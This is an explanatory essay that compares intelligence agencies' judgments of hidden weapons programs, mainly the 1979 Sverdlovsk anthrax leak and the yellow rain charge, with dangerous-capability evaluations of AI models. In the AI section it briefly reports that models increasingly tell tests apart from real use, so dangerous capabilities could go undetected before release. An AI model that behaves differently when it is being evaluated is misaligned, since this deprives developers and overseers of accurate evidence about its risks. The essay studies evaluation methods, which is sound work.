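# Intelligence assessments of weapons capability as precedent for judging AI hazards

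## How analysts judge hidden weapons and how evaluators judge AI models

Intelligence agencies have long had to judge weapons programs that other governments hide. They seldom see the weapon itself, so they infer what a state can make and what it means to do with it from evidence such as overhead images of buildings, equipment orders and defectors' accounts. They have made mistakes in both directions. Western agencies underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program for years and Iraq's programs before 1991, and in 2002 American agencies concluded that Iraq had weapons programs that it did not have.

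AI developers and outside evaluators now make similar judgments about AI models. They give a model a series of tasks and infer from its scores whether it could, for example, help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They don't observe the harm itself, and their evidence is incomplete.

### The intelligence estimate

The most formal American judgment of this kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a document in which the US intelligence agencies agree on an answer to one question and record their dissents. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, produces it. The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section requires the Council to include "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community" in its estimates. An estimate covers only foreign developments and, according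 to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, does not directly compare foreign capabilities with American ones.

The Council described its procedure in the front matter of a declassified estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007). Senior officials or congressional leaders usually ask for an estimate, though the Council sometimes starts one itself. One of its officers circulates terms of reference, which fix the questions, the drafters and the schedule. One or more analysts write a text and the Council criticizes it. Representatives of the agencies then go through it line by line, assign a level of confidence to each key judgment, and discuss the quality of the sources with the people who collected the information. The CIA's clandestine service checks that the draft does not lean on a source that has since fallen into serious doubt. A board of agency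 heads reviews the result. The whole process normally takes at least several months. (The Council's own future is unsettled: Griffin, in *Estimating the estimators*, reported in August 2026 that it had moved into the director's headquarters and lost a number of senior staff.)

Care in preparing an estimate does not guarantee that readers will see the full range of possibilities. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) surveyed 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found that 200 of them examined a single possibility without explaining the alternatives.

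Analysts draw on several kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. Satellite images show buildings, roads and power lines, but very little of what happens inside. Intercepted messages arrive in fragments, and the people talking may suspect that someone is listening. Agents and defectors can report what a scientist or minister is thinking, which images can't show, but they can also lie or pass on hearsay. A laboratory can take apart seized equipment, though that reveals little about the shipments that got through. Inspectors can enter buildings and take samples, but only where the host government lets them in.

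Some of the information that governments use is intended to mislead them, as Butler noted in *The Nature and Use of Intelligence*, a chapter of the official British review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. For weapons programs, hiding evidence from an assessor and planting misleading evidence are usually called denial and deception. Agencies therefore try to check a source (validation) before they interpret its information (assessment), and uncertainty enters at each stage, as openDemocracy's *The Butler report* observes.

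### From an indicator to an intention

Suppose a customs office stops a large fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, on its way to a state-owned company. The fermenter is an indicator, an observable sign that may point to a weapons program. An analyst has to make several inferences from it before concluding that there is a threat.

The first step is to judge from the indicator whether the company has a capability, in this case the ability to grow dangerous microbes in bulk. Fermenters are dual-use, meaning that they have both peaceful and harmful uses. A vaccine maker needs one too, so having one does not establish its purpose. The second step is to judge whether the company could turn that capability into a working weapon. Its staff would need a suitable microbe, a way to keep it potent and a way to deliver it. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn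 by doing and cannot get from written instructions. The last step is to judge intention, which includes whether the country's leaders want such a weapon and whether they would use it.

Intention is the hardest of these to observe, and capability alone does not establish it. In the 2007 estimate, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually if it decided to, but they wrote that they did not know whether it currently intended to develop them. They chose a ten-year horizon because they considered it better suited to estimating capabilities than intentions.

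According to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), analytic judgments are no better than the weakest link in the chain. A conclusion that depends on several uncertain steps is less likely to be true than even the weakest of them. For example, an analyst might estimate a 0.8 chance that the company can grow dangerous microbes, a 0.7 chance that it can turn them into a weapon if it can grow them, and a 0.6 chance that the leadership means to use the weapon if it has one. (These figures are invented.) The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34, so the conclusion is probably false even though each step was more likely than not. An analyst who treats each step as settled before taking the next will miss this. But the 0.34 covers only the route through this one fermenter. The state may have another plant that no satellite has photographed,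 in which case 0.34 is too low for the country as a whole.

How much the fermenter should change the analyst's judgment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If a vaccine company would have ordered the same fermenter just as readily as a weapons laboratory, the ratio is one and the analyst learns nothing about purpose from the seizure, however sinister it looks. The National Research Council gives the example of a government that recalls its diplomats or puts its forces on alert. It may intend to attack, or it may hope to prevent a war.

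Analysts use judgment to fill gaps in the evidence. They may assume that a government that lied about its weapons once is lying again, that a secretive buyer has something to hide, or that a foreign program will resemble their own country's. Such assumptions can be sensible, but they become dangerous when people forget they are assumptions. The Council itself acknowledges that some assessments build on earlier judgments, so a later analyst may mistake an old assumption for a finding. The WMD Commission, the US panel that reviewed the pre-war judgments on Iraq, concluded that one of the main causes of failure was that the agencies had not made clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions.

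### Likelihood and confidence

Estimates grade their claims by likelihood, which is how probable the assessor thinks a claim is, and by confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that likelihood are. In the Council's scheme, high confidence generally means that the information is high-quality or that the question allows a solid answer. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible but not sufficiently corroborated, and low confidence means that it is fragmentary or its sources are in doubt.

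Friedman and Zeckhauser use a coin to show that likelihood and confidence are different. An analyst can be highly confident that a tossed coin has a one-in-two chance of landing heads. An analyst relying on a single report from an untested source might also think there is a one-in-two chance that a certain factory makes weapons, but with far less confidence. In practice, the two estimates differ in how much new information could change them. Close inspection of the coin would hardly shift the first, whereas one visit to the factory could move the second close to zero or close to certainty. Someone who has to act on the second estimate therefore has a good reason to arrange the visit first.

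The Iran estimate states probability and confidence separately when it assesses "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some fissile material usable in a weapon. The agencies thought this more likely than not, but their evidence was poor. Mostly, though, the drafters blurred the distinction they had drawn. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 places in the key judgments where "confidence" expresses how probable something is. For example, the agencies assessed with moderate confidence that Tehran had not restarted its weapons program, but readers cannot tell from the text whether the chance that it had restarted was nearer 20 percent or 60. Friedman and Zeckhauser also wrote that the estimate never states both a probability and a confidence for the same prediction, which is too strong, as the sentence about imported material shows. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on arms control,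 doubted that the confidence levels were independent of the words for likelihood. The coin example suggests that they can be, but analysts under pressure for an answer may not keep them separate.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent organizations also run them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind conducts its evaluations.

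Evaluators begin with threat modelling. They set out plausible ways someone could use a model to cause severe harm, and ask which of the model's abilities would matter. Because they cannot ethically let anyone attempt the real thing, they devise proxy tasks that require the same abilities. They might have a model try to break into a mock computer network, or answer questions about why a laboratory procedure has failed.

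The next step is elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance. They can reword the request, give the model software tools, allow it many attempts, or train it further on similar tasks. Elicitation matters because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research with guidance from more than 100 experts, that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power on each answer. The same underlying model may therefore score poorly one month and better the next as these techniques improve.

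Evaluators define a level of capability at which misuse could occur and set a threshold score on the tasks that corresponds to it. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer can argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the ability, so no special safeguards are necessary. Otherwise, the developer has to prepare protections.

The conclusion that matters, however, is about harm in the world, which no proxy task measures. Shah and colleagues call it naive to argue that if a company's own testers cannot cause proxy harm with a model, then outsiders cannot cause actual harm. They add that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. Proxy tasks can also overstate the danger, because a model that answers hard questions about laboratory work may still be of little use to a novice who has never held a pipette.

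An AI evaluator also reasons in steps, from a test score to a capability, and from there to how much it would help a real attacker. But when the concern is misuse, the relevant intention belongs to an unknown user, not the model, and an evaluator can reasonably assume that a few of very many users will mean harm. When the concern is that a model might itself act against its developer's wishes, the model's own intention matters, and so does something like deception. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

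AI evaluators already use some of the same vocabulary as intelligence analysts, but with a different meaning. In a National Intelligence Estimate, agencies write "we cannot rule out" about an event they think is unlikely but serious enough to mention. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. In this case the phrase describes the limits of the tests and doesn't indicate how likely such help is.

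### Two ways to be wrong

An assessor who has to say yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | The threat exists | The threat does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessor judges that it exists** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Assessor judges that it does not** | Missed threat | Correct all-clear |

A false alarm is a judgment that a threat exists when it does not, and a missed threat is a judgment that no threat exists when one does. Both terms describe the outcome, whereas overreading and underreading describe the inference about capability. Overreading is inferring more capability than the evidence supports. Underreading is inferring less capability than exists, often because the assessor detected none.

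These two faults do not correspond exactly to the boxes in the table. An analyst who overreads weak evidence may be right by luck, and the judgment will be counted in the table as a correct warning. An analyst who believes a program exists but thinks it a tenth of its true size has underread it badly without missing the threat altogether. A careful colleague can catch overreading at the time by comparing the claim with the evidence, but underreading may go unnoticed until someone gets inside the facility.

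Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions based on noisy evidence, helps explain why an assessor went wrong. The National Research Council explains that two people can disagree about the same material either because one understands the situation better or because one is more willing to raise the alarm. The OECS, an online encyclopedia, calls the first discriminability and the second response bias. An agency that lowers its threshold for raising the alarm will miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms. To reduce both errors, it has to get better at telling a weapons plant from a vaccine plant. The right threshold depends on how common the threat is and how bad it would be to miss it.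 The National Research Council advises against predicting a very unlikely event unless there is a very strong signal or a very strong need not to miss it.

The record of weapons assessments is easier to check than that of AI evaluations, because in many cases inspectors, defectors or occupying armies later established what was there. What its overestimates and underestimates can teach an evaluator with only partial AI test results depends largely on why the analysts erred. If they required too much or too little evidence before concluding that a weapons capability existed, the lesson concerns incentives and the consequences of each kind of error, and it may apply to AI with little change. Less of the lesson will carry over if they misunderstood the technology, such as fermenters or centrifuges.

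## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and the "yellow rain" charge

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow. Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of livestock, and its spores can survive in soil for many years. People catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. The route mattered in Sverdlovsk because the city had a military microbiology laboratory, known as Compound 19, and the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and producing germ weapons. Infected meat would not have indicated a violation, but if the victims had breathed in spores from the laboratory, the Soviet government had to explain what the laboratory was doing with anthrax.

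American intelligence agencies concluded within a year that the spores had come from Compound 19. They were right, but some well-qualified outside scientists found the Soviet explanation, tainted meat, credible for most of the following decade. In 1981, the US government accused the Soviet Union of a second violation, supplying a poison that became known as "yellow rain" for use in Southeast Asia. The same agencies supplied the evidence for this charge. One of the scientists who had found the tainted-meat explanation credible led the criticism, and made a much stronger case than the government did.

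### What the agencies inferred in 1979 and 1980

In October 1979, a Russian-language émigré newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported a germ accident somewhere in Russia, with deaths in the thousands. A Soviet émigré told American officials of 40 to 60 deaths. Declassified files summarized in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show that analysts were cautious about these first reports. The CIA considered an accident at a germ-warfare institute one possible explanation, but thought it would be surprising if the Soviets were handling an agent without an effective antidote or vaccine. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had other reports of a military quarantine in Sverdlovsk, but nothing conclusive.

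In January 1980 an émigré magazine published a fuller story, describing an explosion at a military site in early April, a cloud of bacteria and roughly a thousand dead. Analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the defense minister had visited the city. A tip is useful largely because it gives analysts a place and a date to check against material they already hold, even if its details are wrong. Such a search can also mislead, because someone who looks through old images for signs of an accident is likely to find a few.

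By mid-March an interagency panel had concluded, in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, that the disease was "probably pulmonary anthrax" and had resulted from an accident at the military facility. In its view, the nature of the accident and the number of victims strongly indicated more infectious material than any peaceful purpose would require. The panel considered other explanations, including a badly run vaccine program, but found none adequate. All but one member concluded that there was a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological warfare program at the site.

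The exception was the State Department. It agreed that the accident was evidence of biological warfare stocks, but it did not think there was adequate evidence that the facility was currently producing them. Later evidence gives this dissent some support. According to Wampler and Blanton, the Soviets had to stop producing anthrax at Sverdlovsk after the accident, and they set up a plant in Kazakhstan to fill the gap. They do not date the stoppage, so their account can't show whether the State Department was right in March 1980. But an accident in April 1979 was better evidence of what the facility had been doing then than of what it was doing a year later.

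### The tainted-meat account and why it seemed credible

The US Embassy asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry for an explanation in March 1980. Within days the ministry replied that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock and that people had eaten meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. That May, two Soviet physicians published an article that gave a similar account and did not mention any deaths.

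Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist and long-time advocate of a ban on biological weapons, did more than anyone to test this account. The CIA asked him to examine its evidence in 1980, and he was doubtful after reviewing it. He repeatedly asked Soviet officials to let independent scientists into Sverdlovsk. They refused, but he questioned some of the physicians in Moscow in August 1986, and three Soviet health officials lectured on the outbreak in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1988.

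Meselson (1988) reported the physicians' account in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They said that a meat-processing plant southeast of the city had failed to sterilize bone meal properly. A 29-ton lot of the meal went on sale as animal feed on March 25, and the first animal fell ill on March 29. Private owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat. By their count, 96 people contracted anthrax, 79 in the intestinal form and 17 in the skin form, and 64 died. Almost a third of the people with intestinal anthrax worked at one ceramics factory, which had received an infected carcass on April 8. One of the physicians showed autopsy photographs of bleeding in the victims' intestines.

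Meselson called this account "plausible and consistent with what is known" from earlier outbreaks. He wrote that further Soviet documentation might remove any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Several Americans who took part in the 1988 meetings, including the former chief epidemiologist of the Centers for Disease Control, thought the Soviet case was plausible but needed better evidence. Some scientists accepted that there might have been a leak but noted that it could have come from defensive research, which the Convention allows.

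Meselson had several reasons for his doubts, all reasonable at the time. The most important, he explained in the Future of Life Institute interview *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain* (2019), was the incubation period. According to textbooks, people fell ill four to seven days after inhaling spores. A cloud blows past in hours, yet people in Sverdlovsk went on dying for six weeks. Because of this discrepancy, the CIA working group he had joined rated an airborne release only "probable" on a scale of "possible", "probable" and "confirmed".

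American analysts explained the outbreak's six-week length by supposing two routes of infection. Some victims had inhaled spores in early April, and others had later eaten meat from cattle infected by the same cloud. But doctors should then have seen intestinal anthrax in the people who ate the meat, and Meselson found no sign of it in the intelligence reports. Most of these reports were second-hand, from people who had talked to Soviet doctors. He reasoned that if the sources had missed the intestinal cases, they could not be trusted on the cause of the inhalation cases.

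Soviet veterinarians had also reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. One would expect this order if people caught the disease from meat, whereas a cloud would reach people and animals on the same day. Earlier outbreaks also made the meat explanation plausible. The Sverdlovsk region had recorded 35 anthrax outbreaks between 1956 and 1968, and infected sausage had probably killed 27 people in the Russian city of Yaroslavl in 1927. Contaminated bone meal had given anthrax to hundreds of pigs in and around Ohio in 1952.

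Donald Ellis, an American scientist on an exchange visit, was in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979 and noticed nothing unusual. His testimony was evidence against the account in which a thousand people died and the army took charge. But it did not help determine whether the cause was a small leak or bad meat, because a visitor might easily overlook a few dozen deaths from either cause in a city of that size.

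Some of the American evidence was equally uninformative. The 1980 panel had said that Soviet officials usually announced natural epidemics but were silent about Sverdlovsk. Meselson replied that for years the Soviet government had not released even ordinary health statistics. If he was right, silence was about as likely after a natural outbreak as after an accident.

The agencies had a better argument in the pattern of victims. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum by a general on the National Intelligence Council, granted that the new Soviet version was "plausible" but noted that two-thirds of the victims were men, that nearly all were adults, and that no household had more than one case. People who live together usually eat the same meat, so this looked more like an accident at work. The Soviet physicians replied that families kept scarce meat for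 the adult who did the heaviest labor, and that children ate inspected meat at school. CIA analysts were unconvinced, and with reason, because the tainted-meat account needed a separate explanation for each oddity, while an airborne release during working hours explained them all.

### The map of victims

The dispute could make little progress while Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners. In 1990 Russian newspapers began to question the official story. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused the outbreak. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted this, but gave no further information. The question stayed open even in Russia, where the chairman of a committee Yeltsin had set up to oversee disarmament expressed doubt that September. Meselson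 finally arrived with a team in June 1992 and returned in August 1993.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published their results in *Science* in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They had to work without hospital records, because the KGB had confiscated them. They began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate the families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist and Meselson's wife, directed interviews about 43 people on the list and nine survivors. The team also read gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. In all, they gathered data on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

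The interviewers asked where each person had worked and whether by day or night. Meselson recalled in 2019 that the victims' homes were spread across the southern part of the city. Because the suspect meat had come from villages to the south, the homes alone would not have distinguished between the two explanations, but daytime locations did. The team established the home and workplace of 66 patients and worked out where each had probably been during the week of April 2. Of these, 57 had probably been in a strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern city limit. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Of the other six, three had jobs, such as truck driver, that might have taken them into it.

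The movements of five army reservists, together with wind records, dated the release to Monday, April 2. The reservists lived and worked elsewhere but had attended daytime classes at a base next to Compound 19, beginning that day. The city's airport recorded a northerly wind along the strip for most of the day. The wind did not blow that way again before the first patients fell ill on April 4, and fewer than 2 percent of readings during the rest of the month showed wind from that direction. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 km from the laboratory.

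"Bad meat does not blow around in straight lines," Meselson said in the 2019 interview. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio was enormous, because an escape of spores on April 2 would be expected to produce a narrow downwind strip, whereas meat from market stalls would have produced one only by an extraordinary coincidence. Consistent with the map, autopsy slides that Russian pathologists showed the team had the damage typical of inhaled anthrax in tissue from between the lungs.

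Meselson's earlier objections no longer held. If everyone had inhaled spores on April 2, the usual incubation period was nine or ten days, and the longest in a fatal case was 43. Experiments on monkeys, published in the 1950s and 1960s, had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks and that illness can begin from two to about 90 days after exposure. Both sides had assumed too short an incubation period, an error that a library search could have corrected. Because of it, Meselson doubted the airborne release, and the agencies added a second route through meat, which led him to look for intestinal cases that had never existed. As for the animals, the earliest livestock deaths with a documented diagnosis occurred on April 5, a day after the first patient fell ill.

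It is still unclear why none of the inhalation victims was younger than 24. Meselson and colleagues could only suggest that older people were more susceptible or that few young people had been in the path of the cloud.

The agencies were right about the route of infection but wrong about many other details. A 1986 DIA pamphlet, which Einsel attached to his memorandum, described a probable explosion, hundreds of deaths within seven to ten days, perhaps 1,000 or more cases in the following weeks, and total military control of the response. The field team found fewer than a tenth as many cases and learned that soldiers had taken little or no part in the medical work. People who had worked in the Soviet program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent and that there had been no significant explosion. A critic could have found many errors in the American account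 and still been wrong to reject its main conclusion.

### How much anthrax escaped

The field study left the size of the release uncertain. Meselson and colleagues estimated it from the death rate at a pipe-making shop in the ceramics factory, 2.8 km downwind, where about 2 percent of the workers had died. The estimate required knowing how many spores a person must inhale to have a 2 percent risk of death, and that number depends heavily on assumptions about the effects of low doses.

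In one calculation, they took 8,000 spores as the dose that kills half the people who inhale it, and used monkey experiments to estimate how widely individuals differ. The most susceptible people die at very low doses, so nine spores each would kill 2 percent. In the other calculation, they assumed that everyone is equally susceptible, that each spore acts independently, and that the dose that kills half is 45,000. The fraction killed by a dose *d* is then 1 − 2^(−*d*/45,000), which reaches 2 percent at about 1,300 spores, roughly 150 times as many. A model of how a plume spreads in the wind converts these doses into the amount released at the source. The lower dose implies a release of about 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams, and the higher dose implies nearly a gram.

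American officials estimated a far larger release. An Army memorandum of 1981 put it at tens of kilograms, and the DIA in 1986 put it at up to 10 kilograms, at least ten thousand times Meselson's highest estimate. William Patrick, who had spent more than 30 years in biological weapons research, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when they heard Meselson's numbers. The inflated casualty reports probably explain some of the gap, since analysts who believed there were a thousand cases would infer a larger release. But they can hardly account for a factor of ten thousand, and the two sides never reconciled their figures.

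Analysts cared about how much anthrax escaped because they took the quantity as a guide to the laboratory's purpose. Meselson noted that less than a gram could have come from defensive research. Kilograms, they reasoned, could only have come from a weapons plant, and the 1980 panel relied on this reasoning when it ruled out peaceful work. But the amount that escapes from a building is a poor measure of the amount inside, because a factory can leak only a trace through a faulty vent. Testimony from people who had worked in the Soviet program settled the question. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director who defected in 1992, said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and others said that the faulty vent served the production plant. The program as a whole was far larger than American agencies had thought. So the panel was right that the laboratory was making weapons material,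 although one of its main reasons may have been false.

### The yellow rain charge

On September 13, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. Samples from the region contained three mycotoxins, which are poisons made by molds. The United States charged that the Soviet Union had supplied them to its allies in Laos and Vietnam for use against resistance fighters and villagers. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) gives the most even-handed account of what followed.

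Reports of gas attacks had been coming out of Laos since the mid-1970s, mostly from the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists. Refugees in Thai camps described aircraft that released an oily yellow liquid, followed by vomiting, bleeding and death. By the end of 1981 the US government had counted 260 attacks in Laos with at least 6,500 deaths, and another 124 in Cambodia with 981 deaths. Army chemists tested samples for known chemical weapons and found none, and nobody could identify the poison.

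In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist at the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, noticed that the symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, a family of mycotoxins that grow on grain. Officials sent leaf and stem fragments from Cambodia to Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota. He found three trichothecenes in them and none in a comparison sample. Haig spoke within two months of Watson's observation. Joseph Rosen, a chemist at Rutgers University, then reported trichothecenes in a sample that an ABC News crew had brought home. In all, six environmental samples and the blood, urine or tissue of 20 people tested positive.

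In February 1982 the agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate, which is produced faster than an ordinary estimate. They wrote that Soviet-made trichothecenes were "the one hypothesis that best fits all the evidence". They conceded that the case for a Soviet role was not "proof in the scientific sense" but found it "thoroughly convincing". Tucker describes the reasoning as a tapestry in which no strand was strong enough alone but the whole seemed coherent.

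Such an argument is legitimate if the strands of evidence are independent, but these were not. The refugees' symptoms had led Watson to the toxin, and finding the toxin then persuaded officials that the refugees' stories were accurate. Most of the samples also came from the refugees, with no secure record of who had handled them. If the interviews were unreliable, much of the other evidence was doubtful too.

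### Pollen, bees and the missing toxin

The evidence from the yellow spots was the first to fail. In January 1982, a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defense laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples, and all consisted mainly of pollen. American officials continued to believe the spots came from a weapon. At a press briefing in November 1982, they said its makers had added pollen so that the toxin would lodge in the lungs. Watson called it a "very clever, clever mixture". Meselson and Robinson (2008) object in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that this theory required the spots to turn into airborne dust, which they had no tendency to do.

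Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots, even on the same leaf, had the same mixture. A batch of poison made in a Soviet factory would have been uniform. Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, heard a description of the spots and said they were bee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest them.

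It was still unclear whether bee droppings could explain the falling "rain", because entomologists did not know whether tropical bees defecated in large groups. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee specialist went to find out. Near Chiang Mai they saw hundreds of thousands of yellow spots fall over an acre or more within minutes from a swarm flying too high to be seen easily. A US government team saw a similar shower the next month. Refugees who had described chemical attacks looked at leaves spotted with bee droppings and identified the spots as the poison.

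Bees could explain the spots but not trichothecenes in blood, so the charge depended heavily on the laboratory results. No government laboratory could reproduce them. The US Army's chemists tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. Porton Down found none in about 50 environmental and 20 medical samples, and Swedish and French defense laboratories could not reproduce the results either. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same toxins for years, so traces on its glassware could have contaminated the samples.

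Defenders of the charge replied that most of these samples were not the ones Mirocha had tested, and that the toxins had broken down in storage. A Navy researcher did find that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. But the sample with Mirocha's highest reading had reached him seven months after the alleged attack, and neither the Army nor Porton Down could find the toxin in their own portions of it. It is hard to see how the toxin could have lasted seven months before his test and then vanished before everyone else's. Timing is also a problem for the blood results. Army experiments on monkeys showed that the breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours, and refugees took weeks to walk out of Laos.

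The most damaging evidence came from inside the US government. Haig's State Department had stated that the toxins appeared in samples from alleged attacks but never in controls, matched samples from people or places with no exposure. In April 1987 an analyst at the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center tabulated Mirocha's results for 146 people whom the center had recorded as controls and found that 24 were positive. The analyst concluded that the blood and urine samples "cannot be used as evidence that mycotoxins were used".

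Mirocha had found toxins in nearly 40 percent of some 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. If controls never tested positive, one such result would be close to decisive. But 24 of 146 controls, or 16 percent, tested positive, so a positive result was only about two and a half times as likely from an alleged victim as from a control. This likelihood ratio is rough because the two groups are not strictly comparable.

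The interview evidence also proved unreliable when it was rechecked. Army doctors in 1979 had used a questionnaire that assumed an attack had happened, and their interpreters had brought them only refugees who claimed to be eyewitnesses. From late 1983, a joint State and Defense Department team spent about three years in Thailand checking the stories. One man who had said he saw attacks on a village "with his own eyes" had been fighting in a distant part of the jungle. When the team asked him about this, he said he had heard about the attacks from others. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly occurred said he had never experienced one. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks during its first months and found no medical confirmation of any. Its members reported in November 1985 that the information on Laos was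 too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions, but the government never published this finding.

No one recovered a chemical shell, rocket or bomb, although refugees had brought out many samples of yellow spots. A retired CIA officer wrote that he and his colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers without hearing of anything like yellow rain. He said analysts at headquarters and senior officials did not like that answer.

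Meselson and Robinson, who were parties to the dispute, conclude that no chemical or biological weapons were used in Laos or Cambodia except riot-control agents such as tear gas. Tucker is less sure. He notes that bees had always flown over the whole region, yet reports of attacks came only from places where Soviet-backed forces were fighting rebels, and that the reports matched intelligence on military operations better than one would expect from rumor. He thinks some unidentified chemical may have been used. That cannot be excluded, but Haig specifically alleged toxins, and the evidence against that charge is strong. Alibek, who confirmed much worse things about the Soviet program, said he could not imagine mycotoxins being produced on a large scale without his knowledge, though he did not know every part of the program.

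The government kept repeating the charge in reports to Congress, which Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson traced up to the year they wrote *Yellow Rain* (1987). In 1991 Robert Gates, then the nominee for CIA director, admitted that the agency's related allegation about Afghanistan had been false. The government has never withdrawn its claims about Southeast Asia, according to ADST's diplomatic history page *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021). Meselson said in 2019 that the government had conceded a few years earlier that it might have been wrong, but no other account confirms this.

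### A good record in one dispute, a bad one in the next

People on both sides used one case to judge the other. State Department lawyers, preparing a possible formal accusation in about 1982, linked Sverdlovsk closely with the suspected toxin attacks. Wampler and Blanton think the collapse of the yellow rain evidence probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, because the same agencies had made both claims. The editors who introduced his 1988 article grouped the two charges and called the evidence for them largely discredited. Officials treated Meselson's motives as a reason to discount him. In a report the CIA later declassified, one complained that he was working "in a very systematic manner to discredit" the American case.

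A source's record deserves some weight when there is little other evidence. Here it misled people, because the two claims rested on different kinds of evidence. In Sverdlovsk nobody doubted that dozens of people had died of anthrax near a suspected weapons laboratory, and the dispute was over how the bacteria had reached them. In Laos it was unclear whether anyone had been poisoned at all. The CIA's being right about the Sverdlovsk epidemic was therefore little help in judging whether a laboratory in Minnesota had contaminated its samples with dirty glassware.

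The disputes were also about how much proof the government needed before making an accusation. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that "the world is not a courtroom". He thought the yellow rain evidence justified a public protest even if it might not have been enough to convict anyone, because thousands of people could have died while officials waited for certainty. Meselson and his colleagues answered that the government had announced a hypothesis as a conclusion. Tucker suggests that a balance of evidence is enough for voicing concern or demanding an inspection, but that punishing a state requires something near the criminal standard. He adds that any remaining doubt should come from the limits of sound methods, not from careless work.

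That last condition matters more than the choice of standard. A lower standard lets officials act on a probability, but they still have to estimate it, and the yellow rain investigators had skipped the checks they needed to do so. The agencies' judgment of "probable" on Sverdlovsk was a fair reading of the evidence in 1980, and Meselson was entitled to want more. He made his mistake later, when he went from finding the American case unproven to telling the Senate that the evidence favored the Soviet one, because doubts about the American sources were not evidence for the Soviet account.

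### What would have settled each case sooner

The decisive evidence for Sverdlovsk was a list of victims with their daytime whereabouts. The wind records were not secret, and the team obtained them from an archive in Colorado. By March 1980 the DIA also knew that many of the dead had worked at the ceramics factory near the compound. With so few locations and no date for the release, a map would have been suggestive at best. The rest of the data was in a closed city, and the Soviet government kept investigators out for 13 years. The only useful step either side could have taken without Soviet permission was to check the incubation period against the monkey studies. That check would have removed Meselson's main objection and much of the reason for the agencies' awkward second route.

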